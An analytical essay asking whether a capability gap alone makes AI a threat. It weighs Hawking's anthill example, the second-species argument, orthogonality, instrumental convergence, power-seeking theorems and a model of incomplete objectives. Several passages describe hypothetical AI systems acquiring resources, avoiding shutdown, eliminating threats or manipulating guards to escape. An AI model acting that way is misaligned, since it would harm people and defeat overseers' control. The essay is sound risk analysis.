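# Does Superior Capability Alone Threaten the Less Capable?

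## The question and its terms

A common argument about advanced artificial intelligence is that AI systems may come to plan, predict and invent far better than people can, and that a party so much more capable than another is a threat to it. People who make this argument often cite what humans have done to other animals or what empires did to the peoples they met. The argument therefore relies on a general claim about capability and threat, which can be tested on ants, apes and small states as well as on computers. Whether the claim is true affects how the less capable can be protected. If superior capability is a threat by itself, they are safe only where nobody builds the more capable party or where they keep pace with it. If the threat also requires conflicting objectives, or a shortage of something both sides need, there are more ways to intervene.

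A woman is about to build a warehouse on a plot with an anthill. The nest is in the way, so an excavator destroys it. On another day, the same woman sees an anthill in a wood that nobody wants to use, and she looks at it and walks on. Her advantage over the ants in planning, tools and foresight is the same in both cases, but only the colony on the building plot dies.

The building-site example in this pair is well known. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a version of it while answering questions on Reddit, and *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchange. In his version, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project floods a valley with an anthill in it, but bears the ants no ill will. Hawking concluded that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". People quote that line without the next sentence, where he says that a very competent system means trouble *if*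 its goals are not aligned with ours. (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's objectives give weight to what humans want or need.) The anthill in the wood shows why he needed that condition.

A gap in capability does not settle what happens to the less capable, even when the more capable want the land they live on. In February 2020 the carmaker Tesla began clearing 92 hectares of forest near Berlin for a factory. According to DW's *Tesla can cut down German forest for 'gigafactory'* (2020), the company would have to relocate forest ants, reptiles and five bats. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020), citing the Süddeutsche Zeitung, reports that workers were to dig out the ant colonies with "shovels and little diggers". Tesla need not have cared about the ants, because other people with some power over the company took their side. It announced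 the measures after an outcry from environmental groups, and the project needed the approval of the state authorities.

### Capability and power

A capability gap is a large difference in how well two parties can achieve their aims across many kinds of task. The comparison assumes that other things are equal, so both parties have the same tools, starting position and freedom to act. Without that condition, the term would also cover power, which is what a party can actually bring about given its capability, resources, position and allies. A prisoner may be much smarter than all his guards and still be unable to open the door, because they have more power. Anyone who claims that his intelligence alone makes him a threat needs to explain how he would get out.

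Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" for roughly the capability side of this distinction, meaning skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Such skill may not take even humans far without support. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, remarks that in many places a chimpanzee would probably do better than a lone person with no schooling and no help. People have power over chimpanzees as members of large groups with inherited tools and knowledge.

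Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the point in symbols. They write the effective power of an AI system as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where *c* stands for its cognitive capabilities, *a* for its autonomy, *r* for its access to resources, *d* for the authority that people have delegated to it, *k* for its coordination with other systems and institutions, and η for the surrounding environment and controls. They give no form for F, and they do not assume that raising any one factor must raise the risk. So the formula is a checklist and predicts nothing. It does make plain that somebody who argues from *c* alone is silent about everything else on the list, and that a weak system with a large *d* (one that runs a hospital's drug orders, for example) may matter more than a clever one with none.

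Whether people can keep the other factors low while *c* grows is disputed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also split intelligence into capability and power, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends familiar engineering controls such as audits, monitoring and "least privilege", the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. But they call the control problem tractable on the assumption that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than humans working with AI assistance. Their argument therefore does not show that a large capability gap would be harmless, because it assumes there will not be one. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply published by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters rejects the idea that control without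 alignment is enough.

### Harm and exposure

Harm means leaving a party worse off than a stated baseline, so what counts as harm depends on the baseline chosen. The no-interaction baseline fits this question. It is how well off the weaker party would be if the stronger party did not exist. If *w* is how well off the weaker party actually is and *w*₀ is the baseline, there is harm when *w* is less than *w*₀, and the size of the harm is *w*₀ − *w*.

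Suppose a farmer would live at a level of 10 on her own. A trading company arrives and buys her crop on terms that leave her at 12, while it keeps a gain of 90. That may be unfair, but it is not harm in this sense. If the company fences off her well and she falls to 7, it has harmed her by 3. If it leaves after ten years and she drops from 12 back to 10, she is worse off than she was the year before, but she has not been harmed. But if she sold her tools during those ten years and forgot how to farm without the company, so that its departure leaves her at 4, the harm is 6, because she would have kept her tools and skill if the company had never come.

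A baseline that removes only this particular builder gives an absurd result. Another firm might have bought the plot and crushed the same nest, so the ants would be no worse off than in that baseline, and the builder would appear to have done them no harm. The comparison should therefore exclude the whole class of stronger parties, which makes the ants' baseline a plot without builders. For humanity, the baseline is a world without highly capable AI, rather than one that lacks a single company's system but still has its competitors' systems.

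The baseline for harm used here does not include a fair share of the gains. If it did, nearly every dealing between unequal parties would count as harm. But the argument from capability is that the weaker party gets hurt, which is a stronger claim than saying it gets a poor bargain.

A party is exposed to another when it could not prevent the other from harming it, whether or not the other ever does. The ants in the wood are just as exposed as the ants on the plot, since the woman could have kicked their nest apart and they could not have stopped her. A patient under anaesthetic is exposed to the surgeon but is usually better off for the operation. Exposure depends more on power than on capability, so the guards are not exposed to the prisoner while the door holds. Some philosophers regard a condition of this kind as bad in itself. They call it domination, which means being subject to another's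 power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. Their claim is separate from the claim that exposed parties come to harm.

### What the stronger party wants

The two anthill cases differ in the woman's goal and in how the nest relates to it. A stronger party's goals can affect a weaker party in five ways.

Hostility means wanting the other party's loss as an end in itself. Hawking's "evil ant-hater", who steps on ants out of malice, is hostile to them. Rivalry means wanting something that the other party also needs and that only one of them can have, as the builder wants the ground under the nest. Indifference means having no aim that concerns the other party. Bostrom's examples are machines whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi or to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Care means having the other party's good among one's aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025)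 gives the example of an AI system whose final goal is to save humans from harm. It would not drive them extinct, because extinction would harm them. The stronger party may also have no objectives at all, like a system that only answers questions.

These can overlap. The builder is indifferent to the ants because none of her aims concern them, but she is also their rival for a piece of ground. On Sunday she is only indifferent, and that is the only difference between her two days. Indifference is therefore unstable. How often it turns into rivalry depends on how much the stronger party needs and how much is available. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. If this is true, much indifference would turn into rivalry.

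Care is also complicated, because it matters whom the care is for. *Misalignment or misuse?* points out that a system that faithfully pursues the goals of the people who control it will pursue bad outcomes if those people are thoughtless or malicious. Such a system is as dangerous to everybody else as a hostile one, even though the hostility comes from its owners.

A system without objectives can still cause harm when a person or another program acts on its output. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a well-meaning user who follows a mistaken recommendation, and software that carries out a model's output without checking it. They also observe that the same model can answer single questions in one product and run in a continuous loop with tools and memory in another. Whether a system counts as having "no objectives" may therefore depend more on its deployment than on the model inside it.

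### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to become unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. A believer in objective moral truth may object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover that truth and be moved by it. Bostrom replies that, as he defines intelligence, an agent could be superb at matching means to ends and still lack whatever further faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Both claims are about which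 agents are possible and don't establish which are common. Bostrom concludes that people might manage to build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that one that values only the digits of pi is just as possible and probably easier to build. The thesis is therefore an equally good reply to anyone who expects a mind far above ours to be kind, or to be cruel, because of its intelligence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accordingly treats it as one premise among several in the argument for catastrophic risk.

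### What counts as a conflict of objectives

Anyone who denies that a capability gap alone is a threat will probably say that harm also requires conflicting objectives. The strength of that denial depends on what "conflicting" means.

On a wide definition, two parties' objectives conflict whenever one party's plans make the other worse off. The builder and the ants are then in conflict, and so are a motorist and everyone who breathes the exhaust. This makes "no harm without conflict" nearly true by definition, because any plan that harms someone counts as a conflict. The only exceptions are harms done by parties with no plans, and perhaps pure blunders. A person can therefore defend the slogan without knowing anything about builders or ants. Claims about "misaligned goals" also become nearly true by definition when the only evidence for the misalignment is that the system did damage.

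On a narrow definition, only hostility counts. Then the slogan is false, and the warehouse is enough to refute it.

The slogan is worth testing with a definition between these, under which objectives conflict when the stronger party cannot get the outcome it ranks highest without pushing the weaker party below its baseline. This covers hostility and rivalry but excludes cases where the stronger party does damage it could have avoided while still getting everything it wanted. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system meant to make money on the stock market tries to do so but loses its owner's money by guessing a price wrong, although nothing is wrong with its objective. He contrasts this with problems caused by flawed objectives, such as when a system that should supply electricity to two towns supplies only one of them in certain storms.

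A conflict in this middle sense can be fatal to one side even when the other has little at stake. Moving the nest might cost the builder an afternoon's wages. If she slightly prefers to keep the money, there is a conflict, and the colony dies. We can infer little about how badly the weaker party will fare from how much the stronger party wants the thing. We may learn more from what the stronger party would have to give up to spare the weaker one, and whether anything makes it do so.

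### Three readings of the claim

"Superior capability threatens the less capable" can mean any of the following.

- The gap suffices for harm: a party far more capable than another will leave it below its no-interaction baseline, whatever the more capable party wants.
- The gap suffices for exposure: the less capable party could not prevent a harm if the more capable one caused it.
- The gap makes harm more likely, or larger, given some further condition, such as hostility, rivalry or selection (the spread of some variants at the expense of others because they are copied, funded or kept more often).

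The claim that superior capability leads to harm is false if it allows no exceptions, because a walker in the wood can leave an anthill alone. A weaker claim, that harm is the usual result, could still be true, but only a record of cases can settle it. That record will be biased toward harm, because people write down conquests and extinctions but not the cases where the less capable were left alone.

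The prisoner is a counterexample to the claim about exposure. Its defenders have to show that a wide enough gap in capability eventually gives the more capable side power, for instance because the prisoner talks a guard into unlocking the door. At least one well-known pessimist, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, seems to have exposure in mind. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They print part of Yampolskiy's reasoning, which concludes that the problem of controlling a superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run. None of the eight premises they print ascribes a goal to the system, and people who cannot control a system are exposed to it whatever its goals are. But this is one speaker, and the printed premises are a selection from a longer chain. Across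 all the interviews, 76% of conclusions rested on an argument with at least one unstated premise, so a speaker who mentions only the gap may be taking a conflict of goals for granted.

Hawking made the conditional claim, if we include his second sentence. On this view, capability increases the effect of whatever goal an agent has. Bostrom holds that a more intelligent agent will be more resourceful in pursuing its goal, whatever that goal is. A wider gap in capability then makes a hostile party or a rival more dangerous and a caring one more useful. When the harm comes from simple error, greater capability may even reduce it. For example, Carlsmith's trading system would lose less of its owner's money if it were better at predicting prices.

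## The argument from a second, more capable species

People who think superior capability is dangerous often argue from the position of other animals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas now depend on human decisions for their survival, and he asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. The research group AI Impacts reprints that definition on its wiki page *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), along with other statements of the argument. One is from a 2015 talk in which Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees and the Neanderthals never flicked humanity's off switch, though they "certainly had reasons". He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this.

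The name comes from Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most of the mental work that people do. Ngo writes that if such systems don't want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument in a 2024 essay. Its one premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith likes this as an intuition pump but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

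### Why the short version is invalid

Carlsmith's two lines are not a valid argument that humans will come to harm, because the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Suppose the new species wants only to prove theorems, and a few computers in a desert give it everything it needs. It is more powerful than humans, but nobody is worse off.

The same essay describes a real case in which a wide gap in capability led to no harm. The filmmaker Craig Foster dived every day to visit an octopus in a kelp forest off South Africa, with no wish to eat her. He kept visiting for most of her roughly year-long life, and she came to ride on his hand and sit on his chest while he stroked her.

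Carlsmith concludes only that the situation is scary, however, and fear doesn't require proof of harm. Someone who finds an armed stranger in the kitchen can reasonably be afraid before learning what he wants. On this reading, the argument is about exposure to a party with unknown goals. How afraid we should be then depends on how likely those goals are to conflict with ours, which the two lines don't cover. Carlsmith adds the missing clause in his second footnote. He says that, if there is time, he might mention that people would be unable to stop superintelligent AIs whose goals turned out to conflict with human interests. He also points out that AI differs from an alien landing because we get to build these aliens.

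AI Impacts sets out a longer version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it.
2. So a new "species" with better cognitive abilities than ours would take control of the future from us, and little of the future's value would survive.
3. AI will become that species.

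The second step has two conclusions, and the first step supports only part of one. The evidence about land concerns cases where two parties already want the same thing. At most, it suggests that AI systems would tend to win disputes with humans, but it doesn't show how many disputes there would be. The claim that the future would lose most of its value needs a further premise about what the new species would do with its control.

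### How the authors repair it

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), adapted from a chapter of his book, Russell attributes the danger to what he calls the standard model of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. He argues that we cannot specify such an objective completely and correctly, so the machine pursues a goal that leaves out some of what people value. On this account, the omission causes the conflict, and a more capable machine can do more damage in pursuing its goal.

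Ngo replaces the short argument with four claims, each of which he thinks has a significant chance of coming true without a concerted effort to prevent it. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, meaning that they aim at outcomes we would find undesirable and "trade off against our goals". Finally, developing such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future. The third claim adds the conflict that the short argument lacks, and it would not be true of a theorem-prover whose goals required nothing outside its desert.

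In his conclusion, Ngo supports the claims about goals by arguing that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour and that the resulting goals will sometimes grow in scope. He expects them to be misaligned by default because human desires are complex and our tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. He is most confident of the first claim, then the fourth, and less confident of the two about what the AIs will want. The four claims are also less likely to be true together than individually. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four about a 41% chance.

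Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, says in a passage reprinted by AI Impacts that two species will have conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it. He means being the dominant species, so he assumes that AI will want to dominate.

Bostrom's remark about the off switch is about whether the weaker party could stop the stronger one, not whether they would come into conflict, so at best it supports exposure. The analogy is also imperfect, since chimpanzees never built humans or controlled their food supply, whereas people design AI systems and run the power stations. Russell doubts that this would help for long. He says we can no more "just switch it off" than we can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. Even if he is right, Bostrom needs his other claims, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, to get from exposure to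 harm.

### How often people argue from the gap alone

Perhaps everyone who uses the short version of the argument has the longer one in mind. Koçak and colleagues offer some evidence on this in their study of podcast interviews, which included Yampolskiy's reasoning. The study's September 2026 version covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, up to March 2026.

The researchers had two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. A third model, GPT-4.1, checked both summaries against the transcript and combined them. DeepSeek and Claude then listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement, and recorded how the premises fitted together. GPT-4.1 again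 chose or combined the results. Finally, all three models grouped chains of reasoning that relied on the same causal mechanism.

Misaligned goals were the most common mechanism on the pessimistic side of the existential risk debate, with 14 chains from 12 speakers. In these chains, AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue goals unconnected with human welfare. They seek resources and self-preservation to achieve those goals, and so compete with humanity or displace it. Another 6 chains, from 4 speakers, rested on the intelligence gap. In these, a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit people, who cannot control it or negotiate with it and are therefore exposed to manipulation and abuse.

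Some people seem to argue from the capability gap alone, though fewer than argue from goals. Even those who argue from the gap may be assuming something about motives, because an entity that exploits people presumably wants something from them. One optimistic speaker started from the same gap and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that beings with astronomically different capabilities have interests that don't conflict, so a superintelligence would have no reason to fight over human concerns. The gap cannot support both conclusions without a further claim about what the stronger party will want.

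These numbers don't measure how common each view is among experts, because the sample consists of one podcaster's guests. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they were comparing the chains with the summaries. They did not check the later grouping, in which language models separated "misaligned goals" from "intelligence gap".

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

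In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with the drive to dominate. They think the confusion is understandable, since intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and reproduce. But they regard intelligence as an adaptation that supplies the means to a goal and not the goal itself, just as horns or sharp claws help an animal survive without giving it a desire to rule. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI had no need to evolve one. LeCun and Zador conclude that AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

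LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador infer that dominance-seeking is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence, and add that people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

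They do expect people to use AI as a weapon, and they can imagine a world war between armies of superintelligent robots, but with humans in command. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun adds that people have little incentive to build a desire for dominance into AI and good reasons to make it submissive. Five speakers in the same collection make the related argument, across six chains, that AI poses no threat because it lacks evolved drives.

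The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell quotes, makes a similar objection. Pinker says that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, they assume that very intelligent robots would develop goals such as deposing their masters. He also expects the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with serious risks from AI. Russell answers that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, so its existence is no reason to stop doing so. He adds that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima.

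LeCun, Zador and Pinker are right that a drive to dominate doesn't follow from intelligence. This is a good objection to Altman's version and to the claim that a capability gap guarantees harm. But the evidence from elephants gives them less support than they need, because it concerns rank within a species, and the second species argument is about what one species does to another. One species can harm another without wanting to dominate it, as the builder does when her excavator kills ants.

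Russell's reply relies on instrumental convergence. A machine will pick up self-preservation and resource acquisition as subgoals of its objective, without anyone building them in. Even without a fear of death, it will avoid being switched off if it works out that this would make it fail at its task. Instrumental convergence would therefore produce much of the behaviour that LeCun and Zador attribute to instinct, in a system that never evolved.

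Russell says that this holds for "any objective", which is too strong. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. The subgoals become dangerous when the goal reaches far enough into the future and the system searches for every way to achieve it. Grace also describes a system made of a huge number of fixed responses, which could reliably tidy a house without ever searching for new ways to make it tidier. Whether companies will mostly build systems like that is an empirical question, and she sees economic pressures both for and against it.

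Grace also shows how two goals that look compatible can come into conflict. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, a world of red cubes satisfies both. But if there is too little energy for both projects, they become rivals, even though neither has changed their goal. So a conflict can arise without any drive to dominate, though in this example it requires a shortage.

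Other critics say that a truly intelligent machine would not be so stupid as to ruin the world for a trivial task. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Russell quotes, thinks a program could not be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replies that the machine may understand these problems perfectly well, but they are "none of its concern". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took a position close to Brooks's in a debate with Russell. According to the blog post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe for a simple task would lack common sense, so it would be wrong to call it superhumanly intelligent. The blogger thinks they meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant able to influence the future in the service of many goals,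 while Mitchell meant something closer to helpful or benevolent. If intelligence includes good sense about what people want, a more intelligent species would be safer to live with, but a machine that is intelligent only in Russell's sense would be no less dangerous.

### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

The argument also depends on the assumption that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. AI Impacts objects that, in general, more intelligent animals do not seem to dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it isn't clear that they dominate moths in any sense.

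Elephants are more intelligent than moths but are not in charge of them. That could be because intelligence brings little power, or because the two species seldom want the same things, so the elephants have nothing to win. If the second explanation is right, we can infer little from the example about what would happen in a real conflict. But it is still evidence against the idea that the more intelligent species ends up in charge wherever two species meet.

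A second objection is that "cognitive abilities" is too broad. A calculator is better at sums than any human, but it doesn't dominate anyone. Russell thinks arguments from calculators hardly merit refutation, and this one is a poor reason not to worry about AI, since a calculator can do only one thing. AI Impacts makes better use of the example by asking which abilities matter. Russell himself notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, and that this hasn't helped them much. A species can therefore dominate others without being better at everything, and proponents of the argument need to specify which abilities dominance requires.

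The third and most serious objection is that humans owe their position to culture. Grace says that human-level intelligence without culture gets you "nearly nothing". She imagines a Stone Age genius, Alice, and an ordinary present-day American, Bob. Fetching a pot of water could take Alice all day, while Bob can order drinks from other continents because he has inherited the discoveries of a great many people and lives among institutions that let strangers work together.

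Carlsmith tells a story that illustrates this, though he uses it for another purpose. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to use bear spray or electric fences. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Treadwell belonged to the more intelligent species, but he had given up the tools that usually give humans an advantage over bears.

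If Grace is right, an AI system somewhat smarter than any person would not simply outclass humanity. She points out that building the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. An AI system's power would also depend on what society allowed it to do. If it had no legal rights and its wages went to its owners, its work might add little to its own power.

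Grace also argues from differences among humans. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQ scores, is not a major force in the world. But this is weak evidence about a large capability gap, because humans differ from one another far less than they differ from gorillas.

The objection from culture also has a limit, which Grace acknowledges. AI systems can read much of what humans have written, and her best guess is that they will be better than people at extracting information from it and at coordinating with each other. If so, they would be strong in the things that made humans powerful. The premise would then be about the capability of whole groups with their accumulated knowledge, and a second species could surpass us in that too. But it would need access to that knowledge as well as intelligence,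 and people have some control over access.

### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, expresses the worry by asking how many cases we know of in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. He offers one example, a baby controlling its mother. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI systems.

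Hinton's question is about control, and a party can lack control without coming to harm, as the octopus did with Foster. Hinton's exception, a mother and her baby, is more useful than his rule, because the capability gap between them is enormous and the baby is completely exposed to her. If a gap of that size were enough for harm, babies would be in constant danger from their mothers.

The baby controls its mother only through what she already wants. Its crying gets her up because she wants it fed and comfortable, and would have no effect on someone who didn't care. In his essay, Carlsmith quotes the filmmaker Werner Herzog as saying that male bears sometimes kill cubs so that the females will stop producing milk and be ready to mate again. The cubs usually seem to be those of other males. A small cub is as helpless before its mother as before one of these males, so their motives can explain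 why one feeds it and the other kills it, but the gap in capability cannot.

Hinton therefore proposes to leave the capability gap in place and change what the stronger party wants. The example of mothers shows that this arrangement is possible, but not how to produce it in a machine. Mothers' care for their babies evolved over a long history in which neglectful mothers left fewer descendants, and AI systems have no such history with us.

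The baby also has only narrow control over its mother. It can get her to feed it, but it can't get her to cancel a vaccination, because she decides what is good for it. If advanced AI cared for people in this way, people might live very well and still have little say in what happened to them. Russell's gorilla problem would remain unsolved, since he defines it by whether humans keep their supremacy and autonomy, not by whether anyone gets hurt.

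## Harm without hostility through side effects and mistakes

Hinton wants developers to give AI systems an aim involving people. A highly capable system with no such aim could still hurt people by taking something they need or by acting on a false belief.

An indifferent party takes something from a weaker one only when both have a use for it, as the builder and the ants both had a use for the same ground. So anyone who expects an indifferent AI to take things from people has to show that it would often need what people need.

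### How indifference could turn into rivalry

The usual argument that a highly capable agent would harm people even without hostility is instrumental convergence, which goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and a 2012 paper by Bostrom. They argue that acquiring resources, surviving, keeping one's present goal and becoming more capable all help achieve almost any goal. People need many of the same resources and may try to switch the agent off, so it has reason to take resources from them and stop them from interfering. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's conclusion that a system whose only goal is to calculate pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, "to eliminate potential threats".

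The risk of unintended harm depends largely on whether the system's goal is open-ended. A system that has to print the first million digits of pi is finished once it has printed them, but one that has to find as many digits as it can will always have a use for another computer, and eventually for the electricity people use to heat their homes.

### Whether agents would pursue what is useful to them

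Gallow thinks Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he says he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take.

To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether she is more likely to choose a particular option than chance, which is one in *n* for *n* options. He finds that Sia tends to favour choices that leave less to luck, that preserve her present desires, and that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He concludes that these results at best weakly support the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

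Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks the more basic question of what it means for a resource to "promote" a goal.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can choose among, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost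 certainly choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and for these the result often gives no answer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. The first, a veto, lets it rule out one outcome and leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The second, a favourite, lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the other three prefers the veto, because the favourite would leave a 1/6 chance of the outcome it dislikes. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the favourite, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. We can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose unless we know something about its goals.

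Tarsney's result is more informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying. The result predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power. The size of the capability gap therefore matters, because an agent only slightly ahead of everyone else is unlikely to get such a chance.

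An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the exact conditions for others to work out.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that predicting catastrophe requires showing that many AI agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He points out that an agent's other values can limit how far it goes to get something useful. Money would help him, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

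Thorstad argues that a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) doesn't show that most agents would avoid being switched off. The theorem concerns an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. For most ways of assigning the rewards, moves that keep more options open are at least as likely to be best, and an agent that has been switched off has no options left. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same count of options, most agents should go to Dreamland and stay there. If they would, offering them Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. If they would instead notice that all these states are much alike, we can learn little from counting options about how they would treat an off switch.

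Dreamland is a good objection to the theorem. The bank example is less convincing against the worry about indifferent agents, because Thorstad stays out of the bank because of other things he values, and an indifferent agent may value none of them. He doubts that developers will release systems so badly misaligned, partly because of how the language model GPT-4o responded when he told it to imagine itself a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused and gave moral reasons. But a model's answers in a chat are weak evidence of what a system will do when it works for hours on its own.

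### An objective that leaves something out

An AI system can harm people if its objective includes only some of what they want. Suppose people have ten units of a resource to split between two goods, A and B. Their welfare is √A + √B, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. They start with 2 units of A and 8 of B and hand control to an agent whose objective includes only A.

| A | B | Welfare |
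|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The agent has the same objective, with the same omission, in every row, and only the amount it can move differs. An agent that can shift three units makes people better off, and one that can shift six leaves them where they started. One that can shift all eight leaves them 1.08 below their baseline. The last unit accounts for 0.84 of that drop, more than three times what they gained on the way to an even split.

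*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people care about several features of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. More of any feature is better for people but uses up a shared budget. The agent keeps increasing its objective, either forever or until it can increase it no further. If it reaches a stopping point, every feature left out of the objective will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could reduce that feature further and use the freed budget to increase one that the objective includes.

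Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, roughly speaking, any big enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad for people. (Formally, for every level of welfare *u*, the feasible states with welfare of at least *u* must form a compact set.) Diminishing returns or rising costs can make this condition hold. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. In the ten-unit example, B can't fall below zero, so welfare never drops below 3.16. If a law kept B from falling below 2, the agent would stop at (8, 2) and people would be no worse off than at the start, although its objective would be just as incomplete.

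"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they give the system only the first two because those are easier to measure. In the simulation, overall welfare rises at first and then falls below its starting level. The same thing eventually happens whichever two of the four they choose.

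This result depends on the shared budget. If the agent could make more of A without drawing on B, leaving B out of its objective would harm no one. The theorem therefore shows how an incomplete objective and a shortage can together make a useful agent harmful as it becomes more capable, not that capability is harmful by itself.

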